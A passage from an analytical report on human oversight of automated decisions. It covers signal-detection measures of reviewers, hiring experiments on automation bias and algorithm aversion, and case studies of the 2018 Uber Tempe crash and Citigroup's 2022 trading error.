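The calculation needs two numbers. H is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects, and F is the share of right recommendations that she rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that a share of one half becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. Then:

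d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The value d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures the overseer's discernment. It is zero if she rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The value c measures her reluctance to reject. It is zero if she approves wrong recommendations at the same rate as she rejects right ones, and positive if she leans towards approval.

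Suppose the delivery company's hurried reviewer has H = 0.30 and F = 0.02 (invented numbers). Since z(0.30) is −0.524 and z(0.02) is −2.054, her d′ is about 1.53 and her c about 1.29. A second reviewer with more time for each file has H = 0.75 and the same F.

| | Hurried reviewer | Reviewer with more time |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment, d′ | 1.53 | 2.73 |
| Reluctance, c | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| Wrong recommendations approved per day, out of 4 | 2.8 | 1 |
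| Right recommendations rejected per day, out of 36 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The second reviewer's c is lower mainly because she is better informed, not because she is bolder. If both bell curves in the model are equally wide, as these formulas assume, e raised to the power d′ × c gives the strength of evidence a reviewer requires before she rejects a recommendation. The hurried reviewer rejects when what she sees in the file is at least 7.2 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. For the second reviewer, the figure is 6.6. They set nearly the same standard, but the second reviewer more often finds evidence that meets it.

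### Why a low rejection rate does not prove bias

The hurried reviewer rejects fewer than two of her 40 recommendations a day, about 5%, although 10% are wrong. She lets errors through because she cannot recognise them in the time she has, not because she defers too much to the software. Before she opens a file, the odds are nine to one that the recommendation is right. If she wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, and considered wrongly clearing a driver as bad as wrongly penalising one, she should reject only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right. Her standard is 7.2 times, so she is slightly readier to reject than that.

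The same reasoning explains why people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If only one recommendation in 100 were wrong, the standard would rise from 9 to 99. If the hurried reviewer followed this rule, she would catch about 1% of the errors, compared with 25% when one in ten is wrong. She would therefore miss a larger share of the errors as the software became more accurate, even if she never got bored or complacent.

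The result changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the company considers it ten times worse to penalise an innocent driver than to clear a guilty one. The standard then falls from 9 to 0.9, and the hurried reviewer is far too reluctant to reject. The standard she ought to apply depends on how the company weighs the two mistakes, so it cannot be inferred from her rejection rate.

To find out whether the software biases her, the company would have to compare her decisions with and without its recommendation, for example by giving her some files with the accusation attached and similar files without it. An accusation from software that is usually right is evidence of fraud, so she could reasonably lean somewhat towards approving the recommendation when she sees one. But if she spots a scanner fault in the files without an accusation and disregards the same fault in files that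 have one, she shows automation bias.

The company would need many cases for this, because a five-day week contains only 20 wrong recommendations. A reviewer who catches 30% of them would reject six a week on average, but two or ten in a given week would not be surprising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions, so a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Experiments with recruiters can show more directly how people treat wrong advice about job applicants.

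### Rejecting good advice

Overseers can also trust a system too little. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce mistakes and biases, and an overseer who rejects a correct output creates an error that the system would not have made. At the delivery company, a driver who steals parcels keeps his job if the overseer rejects the system's correct finding against him. In a hospital, a nurse who has heard too many false alarms may ignore a real one.

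A randomised trial published in 2024 suggests how much worse people can do when they don't use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a large language model and some with conventional resources only. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

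The physicians with access to the model would apparently have done better by following it more closely. Some may have asked it poor questions or hardly used it, so the scores do not show that they read its good advice and rejected it. Written cases also leave out the work of getting information from a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which similar help modestly improved physicians' performance, so the result may depend on how physicians work with the system.

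An aid can make results worse if people distrust it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

Telling overseers to be more critical is therefore risky if they have no better way of recognising mistakes. To catch three of the day's four errors without getting better at telling errors from correct recommendations, the hurried reviewer would also have to reject about seven correct ones a day, instead of fewer than one. Skitka's experiment on training measured how often students missed events and followed wrong instructions, so it does not show whether the students who learned about these errors also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

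## How well people correct AI advice in hiring

Laws on human oversight rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes and stop it from discriminating. Hiring is a good place to test whether they do, because researchers can show hundreds of people the same applicants and vary only the software's advice. In two large experiments, people's choices reproduced much of the software's bias, while recruiters at a Danish job portal seem to have removed some of it.

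### Biased advice about equally good applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unsuitable. Names and memberships of student or heritage associations signalled each man's race.

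Participants did the first round without advice. In the other three, a simulated AI system gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. To create the moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the preferences of three real language models. The severely biased system recommended only white applicants or only non-white ones.

With three places for four qualified people, every valid choice contained either two white applicants or two non-white ones. For the high-status jobs, the researchers estimated these rates:

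| Advice | How often the system favoured white applicants | How often participants chose two white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Under moderate bias, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the system's. Under severe bias, the participants resisted slightly. Without advice, each qualified applicant had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the system recommended only white applicants, a non-white applicant's chance fell to about 55%. It would have fallen to 50% if participants had followed the system completely, so human review recovered roughly a fifth of the loss.

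The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. The researchers also discarded about a third of the rounds, some because participants had picked the unsuitable applicant and others because of an error in the recommendations shown.

A more basic difficulty is that the qualified applicants were equally good, so no single choice of three people was wrong, even when a participant used the recommendation to break a tie. The discrimination appeared only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices. Each participant saw only one severely biased list, so they had no chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who sees such lists every week might notice one, but a law that only requires her to review one case at a time does not require her to look for it.

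### Professionals who could see the bias

People who make such decisions for a living might do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The personnel professionals, half of the sample, chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the people they hired had solved more sums. The bankers chose borrowers in a similar game about repaying a loan.

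One group decided without AI advice. A second got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how an applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade.

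Without advice, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the gap between nationalities. The generic system reversed the gender gap in favour of men and also steered choices against Italians. Human review did not prevent discrimination even though the reviewers knew about it.

But the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

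In the experiment, AI advice had a small effect on overseers, and discriminatory advice had as much effect as fair advice. The Joint Research Centre's own policy team has described these results in two ways that sound contradictory but are compatible. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its designers had made it fair.

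A small effect can still matter to an employer that makes many decisions. Suppose its managers choose 1,000 times between a man and an equally good woman, and the software always recommends the man. If they follow the software 55% of the time, they will hire 550 men and 450 women, even though they overrule it in 45% of cases.

Most participants would have earned more by always following either system. Those who had advice earned no more than those who decided alone, so those advised by the generic system took on some of its bias without earning more from its predictions. They had a financial reason to discriminate, because using gender and nationality made the generic system more accurate (91% for hiring, against 85% for the fair one). The researchers calculated both figures without separate test data, so they may be too high. Little money was at stake, as personnel professionals earned €6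 on average.

One likely reason the American participants followed their system so much more closely is that their applicants were equally qualified, which left little besides the system's advice to decide between them. The Europeans compared people who differed in age, education, income and interview score. They had also just written down which characteristics they valued, and may have wanted to stick to them.

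### What made people less biased

As a possible remedy, Wilson and colleagues had half the participants take an implicit association test before screening applicants, and the rest take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black men for high-status positions.

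The evidence that the test helped is promising but weak. The order of the tasks mattered overall, but no individual comparison between the two orders was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so if the test helped, it may simply have reminded them of stereotypes. The analysis also pooled all the rounds, including those without advice, so it does not show that the test made people better at resisting biased software in particular.

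Recognising a bias may help people resist it. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. These participants' choices changed by 4% on average when the severely biased system followed familiar stereotypes, for instance by recommending only white men for high-status jobs, and by 49% when it went against those stereotypes. They may have known what ordinary discrimination looks like and guarded only against that kind.

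The generic system still influenced the professionals in Italy and Germany, even though they had a warning and could see the grades for gender. Some may have thought following the advice was part of the job. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals and found that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The interviewees also asked for guidance on when to override the software and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

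Making the software fairer worked better against gender bias than relying on reviewers to correct it. However, professionals who preferred a certain type of applicant acted on that preference to the same extent in all three groups. A fair system can therefore remove the bias that software would have added, but not the reviewers' own bias.

### Better software and less checking

An earlier experiment suggests that better software can make its users worse at their jobs. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering post. The recruiters had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, which he knew because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested it. He gave each recruiter perfect AI, good AI, poorer AI or no AI, and told them which they had.

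Recruiters with better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with poorer AI. Recruiters with poorer AI spent more time on each CV and were less likely to select the recommended person automatically. They also learned to work better with their system.

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. An applicant is either suitable or not, and p is the share who are suitable. The software gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. Its precision is a, where a = 1 means that the score is worthless and higher values mean that it is more informative. A recruiter who sees the score should put the probability that the applicant is suitable at:

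P = p·sᵃ⁻¹ / [p·sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p)·(1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

She can then follow the score, or check the application herself and be certain of the answer. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and checking subtracts C from her payoff. Checking is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C, where the score leaves her unsure. With more precise software she is unsure less often, so she checks less.

Suppose half the applicants are suitable and a check costs her 0.2. The model then gives these results:

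| Precision, a | Errors if the software decides alone | Applications she checks | Errors if they work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6% | 1.2% |

In this model, when the software's error rate falls from 35% to 25%, the combined error rate of the recruiter and the software nearly triples, because she stops checking many of the applications the software gets wrong. If the software improves much further, the combined rate falls again. The recruiter is acting rationally, since each check she skips would have taken more effort than it was worth to her. An employer that bears the cost of a bad decision might still want her to check.

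The model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which makes poor software look better than it is. If recruiters sometimes erred when they checked, their decisions with worthless software would no longer be perfect. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this simplification but argues that the combined accuracy of recruiter and software could still fall as the software improved.

Inattention cannot explain all of Dell'Acqua's results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account by Ethan Mollick in which recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled". But a recruiter who mindlessly followed a perfect system would have made no mistakes, so any errors made with perfect AI must have come from recruiters who overruled it. Dell'Acqua's most experienced recruiters fit this explanation. They improved on poor advice by thinking for themselves, but the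 same habit harmed their results when the advice was perfect.

Later work supports parts of this account. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also overruled advice that would have earned them more, and Wilson and colleagues found that people can follow a system closely even when it is biased. Neither team compared reviewers' effort across systems of different quality, so neither study confirms or refutes Dell'Acqua's main claim that better software makes people try less hard. The HBS AI Institute, where he has worked, has since presented his experiment as foundational research, but its article discusses the original results and is not an independent replication.

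### Recruiters who corrected the software

The most encouraging evidence comes from recruiters doing their ordinary work. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 suggested candidates, but they can skip it and search for themselves. The researchers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

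They divided the share of available women whom recruiters selected by the corresponding share of men. A ratio of 1 means recruiters selected women and men at equal rates, and a ratio below 1 means they selected women at a lower rate than men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top suggestions, if recruiters had contacted them without review | 0.70 |
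| People contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found in the recruiters' own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the software would have, and a slightly more balanced group than colleagues who ignored it. (Kaya and Bogers give the second difference as 0.063, but their averages differ by only 0.041.)

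The recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on how difficult a vacancy looked and its industry. The two sets of vacancies may therefore differ in ways that affect the ratio, so the small advantage over manual searching is uncertain. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 and the people they chose from it had a ratio of 0.79, so their review removed more than a quarter of the gap.

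How the recruiters did this is unclear. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from them, so they could not easily have favoured women on purpose. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny helped. When recruiters used the list, the ratio rose from 0.73 among people whose summaries they saw to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. In both experiments, by contrast, reviewers could see the characteristic the system discriminated on. Hiding it may make an overseer's own preferences less of a problem, though none of these studies tested that.

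Men and women often look for different jobs, so the ratio does not directly measure discrimination. But when the researchers compared people within the same occupation, women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 job categories. Jobindex also rarely learns who gets hired, so the study covers only who received a message. One of the study's two authors works for Jobindex.

Kaya and Bogers also cite two studies in which human involvement helped. In one, human review combined with tools for correcting unfair software reduced differences between age groups in who was selected for interviews. In the other, giving people lists with equal numbers of men and women reduced gender bias in some occupations but not in others, where the people choosing had strong preferences of their own.

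### What employers would have to record

Recruiters at Jobindex skipped the list for 21,695 vacancies, or 37%. This is a rare figure from real personnel work, but it is not an override rate, because a recruiter who skips the list does not reject anyone on it. She may expect to find people faster herself. None of the studies described so far measured how often managers reject software's recommendations to discipline or dismiss workers.

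Even a true override rate would not show whether managers make decisions fairer. Suppose software recommends dismissing 24 of a company's 600 men (4%) and 24 of its 400 women (6%), and managers reject six of these recommendations, an override rate of 12.5%. If all six concern women, the company dismisses 4% of its men and 4.5% of its women, so the gap narrows from 2 percentage points to 0.5. If all six concern men, it dismisses 3% of its men and 6% of its women. Women are then twice as likely as men to lose their jobs, although the override rate is the same.

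To find out which of these is happening, an employer would have to keep more than a log of approvals:

- every recommendation as the software first issued it, with the final decision beside it;
- the decisions managers took about workers whom the software had not flagged;
- for a sample of cases, the manager's own view before she saw the recommendation;
- anything that later showed a decision to be right or wrong, such as a successful appeal;
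- the gender, age and other relevant characteristics of the workers, stored where reviewers cannot see them.

Employers may be reluctant to collect data on personal characteristics such as gender. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from considering it. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer many people's gender from their first names, a method that was correct for about 95% of the people they tested it on. An employer can hide such data from its reviewers and still use it to check their decisions, although data protection law limits the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin.

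### From hiring to dismissal

These findings only partly apply to dismissals. Participants in the experiments lost a few euros or nothing when they chose badly. A manager who dismisses the wrong person may face a tribunal, an angry team and a colleague she has known for years. That might make her check more carefully, but she may also have grudges or targets that volunteers in an experiment do not.

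A bigger difference is whether the affected worker gets a chance to speak. Participants in the experiments saw applicants only as lines on a screen and could not ask them anything. Real applicants are seldom heard before they are rejected either, and Italy's rule on effective decision-makers does not cover their selection. But a driver accused of theft can answer the accusation, so the experiments probably understate what a reviewer can achieve if she listens to him and has time to check his account. They are a better guide to what happens when the delivery company's reviewer hurries through 30 files with little information beyond the accusation.

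A hearing is less useful against discrimination. Suppose the company's software examines location records only for drivers at one depot, where most of the staff are migrants. If every driver it flags did steal parcels, a careful reviewer would be right to confirm each accusation. But drivers at the other depots who steal just as often would keep their jobs, and the reviewer could not learn this from the files she reads.

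## When not intervening is a failure

A reviewer who had no way of learning about a mistake has not failed by letting it through. An overseer's inaction is a failure only if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

1. Did she have a duty to act?
2. Did she have a signal that something was wrong?
3. Did she have the power to change the outcome?
4. Did she have enough time to notice the signal, decide and act?
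5. Would acting have prevented the harm, or at least reduced it?

These five questions resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but those conditions are about whether a person is in a position to oversee a system at all. The questions here apply to a single occasion, when even a capable overseer can fail.

A signal counts if an attentive person in the same job would have noticed it, whether or not the overseer did. Otherwise a guard who slept through an alarm could excuse himself by saying he never heard it. The comparison must assume the same working conditions the overseer had, including the workload and equipment.

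If the answer to any of the five questions is "no", the overseer's not intervening was not a failure, but someone else may have failed. If she had no time because her employer gave her four people's work, the same questions apply to the employer. The answers show only whether someone failed to intervene, not whether that person deserves blame or owes compensation.

### Why signals look clearer afterwards

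People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how easy the outcome was to foresee, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. An investigator starts from the harm and works back to the warning that preceded it, but the overseer saw that warning among many others that were not followed by harm.

Suppose some of the delivery company's files have a gap in the van's location record. On a typical day the gap appears in two of the four files where the software is wrong, and in nine of the 36 where it is right. An investigator looking into one wrongful dismissal finds the gap and wonders how the reviewer could have missed it. But that morning she had 11 files with a gap, and in nine of them the driver had committed fraud. The gap raised the chance that the software was wrong only from 10% to about 18%. Checking all 11 files properly would have taken her eight hours and 15 minutes, longer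 than her working day, and she would still have missed the two mistakes in files without a gap.

Investigators can limit hindsight bias by counting how often the same signal appeared when nothing was wrong. They can also mix the disputed file with ordinary ones and ask a colleague who does not know the outcome to judge them all at the normal pace. Investigators cannot repeat an accident, but they can at least reconstruct what the operator could have seen at each moment.

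### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

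| Seconds before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
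| 1.2 | Registers an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | – | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They made it delay emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and they relied on the operator to step in.

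Vasquez had a duty to act. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road, keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. Uber also banned them from using phones. She could also have intervened, because braking, steering or accelerating would have switched the system off at once.

It is harder to judge whether Vasquez had a signal. The car's alert came far too late to help, so any signal had to come from the road. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The dashboard video seems to support her, because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much brighter than in the video. Streetlights lit Herzberg's path, and nothing blocked the view.

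A police test may overstate how far away Vasquez could have seen Herzberg. An officer driving the same car spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, but was travelling at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. The NTSB made a more careful estimate. It accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still coming out of a bend. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on a straight road 243 feet from the point of collision, and Herzberg was within the area that drivers normally scan.

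The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The lower figure seems cautious. At the deceleration police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. Once the car was on the straight, the operator therefore had 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds at that speed, before she had to brake fully.

Braking would probably have saved Herzberg even if the car had not stopped. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its emergency braking would have performed if Uber had not disabled it during automated driving. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 simulations, which varied Herzberg's movements, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are optimistic, but they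 suggest that a driver did not need to react exceptionally fast.

For an attentive operator, the answer to all five questions is therefore yes. But Vasquez spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not. According to Fox News, her lawyers later claimed that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show played. She pleaded guilty, so the claim was never tested at trial. If it is true, Uber's communications contributed to the distraction, but she was still not watching the road.

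*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, questions whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. The alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to make good use of it. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and doing so would have given her several seconds to respond.

It is doubtful that anyone can watch a car drive itself for hours without losing attention. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and it called the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had completed that route 73 times with the system in control. Uber therefore had reason to expect its operators to stop paying attention, though this does not excuse her for watching a television show.

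### What Uber could have done earlier

Uber also failed to intervene, though it had months to do so. It ran the tests, so it had a duty to supervise the operators. It recorded them on camera, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it used the recordings to identify 18 who had broken the phone ban. Company policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but Uber dismissed only nine and retrained the rest. It checked recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a colleague, so more operators had probably broken the ban. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

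Uber had also removed a safeguard. Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat of each car and recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave the driver a tablet for this task and dropped the second operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

It is less certain that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. A colleague looking at a laptop might have missed her too, although Vasquez would have found it harder to stream a show with someone beside her. Live monitoring would probably have worked better. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Such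 a camera would have alerted her and her supervisor then.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. They also included Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB explains crashes but does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

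Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The county attorney who first reviewed the case concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported. If she completed it, the court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour.

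The five questions don't explain why the law treated Vasquez and Uber so differently. The answers for Uber are at least as bad as those for Vasquez on every question except how directly the inaction led to the death. But a crime requires more than a failure to intervene, and prosecutors usually find it easier to prove a crime against a person at the wheel than against a company whose many small decisions put that person there alone.

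### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell US$58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created an order worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, describes what followed.

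The trader checked only one field of the order, which showed a value of −58,000,000 because a price feed was unavailable and the software used a price of minus one. This looked like the figure the trader expected, although other fields on the screen showed the true total.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of these were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading all the warnings. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A last box showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

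The box of warnings was probably a weaker signal than it now appears. A soft warning appeared whenever a basket of shares exceeded $100 million, and this trader was hedging part of a deal worth over $1 billion, so such warnings may have been routine. But the last box showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, which could not have looked normal. The trader had a duty to check that total and could have cancelled the order before any shares were sold. The FCA does not suggest that the software forced a quick answer. So the trader, like Vasquez, failed on all five questions.

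Other people could still have limited the damage. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and another desk was covering for it. Within six seconds, that desk's monitoring system received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Nobody could have read them one by one, but a burst of that size was a warning sign. The desk did not pass the alerts on. When share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why.

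The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after placing it. By then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares, an index of European shares had briefly fallen about 4%, and the firm had lost $48 million. If the system sold at an even pace of about $100 million a minute, the covering desk would have prevented roughly $900 million of the sales by stopping it after five minutes. The fifth question can therefore have a partial answer, because an intervention too late to prevent a harm may still reduce it.

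In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup's London brokerage £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The regulators penalised the firm for its controls, not for the trader's typing error. London had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. Such a limit would have cancelled the whole order. The firm added one 11 days after the error.

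Citigroup had also been warned. The PRA had repeatedly criticised its trading controls, and in May 2018 the firm lost $2.7 million after the desk that would later cover for the absent team noticed an alert about a rejected order too late. The monitoring system did not rank alerts by size, so an urgent one could be listed below trivial ones.

The Tempe prosecution punished an individual and the British fines punished a company, but the cases involved different harms and different law, so the outcomes do not show that the trader behaved better than Vasquez. Because the UK regulators were enforcing rules that require firms to have effective controls, they had to ask why the company had not stopped one person's mistake sooner.

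### The reviewer with 12 minutes a case

Suppose the delivery company's reviewer has 40 files to review in a day. She checks ten properly, at 45 minutes each, and approves the other 30 after a minute each. One of those 30 contains a mistake. She had a duty to review that file and the power to reject it, and rejecting it would have spared the driver. But if only a proper check would have revealed the mistake, she did not fail to intervene, because she had no sign of it and no time to look for one.

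Whether the overseer had enough time depends on her whole workload. She could have checked any one of the 40 files properly, but not all of them, and nothing indicated that she should choose this one. The driver's lawyer might object that she did have 45 minutes for this file, because she spent that long on ten others, but this again relies on hindsight.

The answer could change if a check shorter than an ideal investigation would have been enough to find mistakes. Suppose comparing the delivery scan with the van's location takes ten minutes and exposes three of the day's four mistakes. She could do this for all 40 files in 400 minutes, within her working day. If she knew about this check and skipped it, she failed the three drivers it would have cleared.

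Suppose she watches television all day and approves everything. Each innocent driver individually has a weak complaint, because even a diligent reviewer who picked ten files at random would have had only a 25% chance of checking his. Over a five-day week, though, such a reviewer would have found five of the 20 mistakes on average, with only about a one in 400 chance of finding none. The overseer's inaction therefore almost certainly harmed someone, even if nobody can say whom. An employer or court that asks the five questions only about single files would miss this.

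She also has a duty to report the overall problem. By the end of her first day, she knows that 30 files are going through without a proper check. If she never tells the company, her silence may itself be a failure, provided the company would have acted. The company has less excuse because it set the workload, can calculate the same shortfall, and could hire three more reviewers or recommend fewer penalties. On every day that it does neither, the answer to all five questions is yes for the company.

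### Told to keep pace

Suppose the reviewer notices that scanners at one depot record parcels as delivered when drivers load them into the van. She tells her manager, who tells her to keep closing 40 files a day.

She now has a signal for every file from that depot. If there are eight such files a day, she can check them all properly in six hours and has nearly four minutes for each of the other files. The manager's instruction does not prevent this, so she fails if she approves the eight unread. If there are 30, she cannot check them all at the required pace. She can still reject any that she already knows to be wrong, but she is not responsible for finding the other wrong ones.

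The manager has failed even though he has never opened a file. Once she told him about the scanners, he had a warning and could have suspended penalties from that depot in a few minutes. A dated message to him would be her best evidence that she did what she could. A way to report the problem to someone else would help still more. After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced a procedure that lets any employee report a safety concern and request that testing stop, according to the NTSB.

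It is worse if the manager orders her to approve a file she believes is wrong. She might say that refusing would not have saved the driver, because the manager would then have approved the file. That may be true, in which case the answer to the fifth question is no. But this excuses only her failure to stop the manager, and she also approved the dismissal herself.

### Overriding a correct decision

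An overseer can also intervene when she should not. Suppose the reviewer clears a driver because his van's location record places him miles from the address where he claimed to have delivered a parcel. She concludes that the scanner was faulty, but it later emerges that he scanned the parcel himself and kept it.

The second question then becomes whether she had good evidence that the software was right. The outcome alone doesn't show whether she decided well. Her decision was careless if the customer's complaint and the driver's record pointed to theft and she did not read them. But if everything she could reasonably check pointed to a faulty scanner, she made a good decision that turned out badly.

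Hindsight is just as unfair to overseers who intervene. If an attentive operator had braked hard in Tempe and Herzberg had stopped in the next lane on her own, the recording would have shown a car stopping abruptly for a pedestrian who was never in its path. A supervisor might have called the intervention unnecessary, but braking would have been right because the operator could not have known that Herzberg would stop.

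Braking for every doubtful object could cause other accidents, such as rear-end collisions. Uber therefore expected its operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. An employer has to set such a threshold before anything goes wrong, and apply it to mistaken approvals as well as mistaken overrides.

### Information that never arrived

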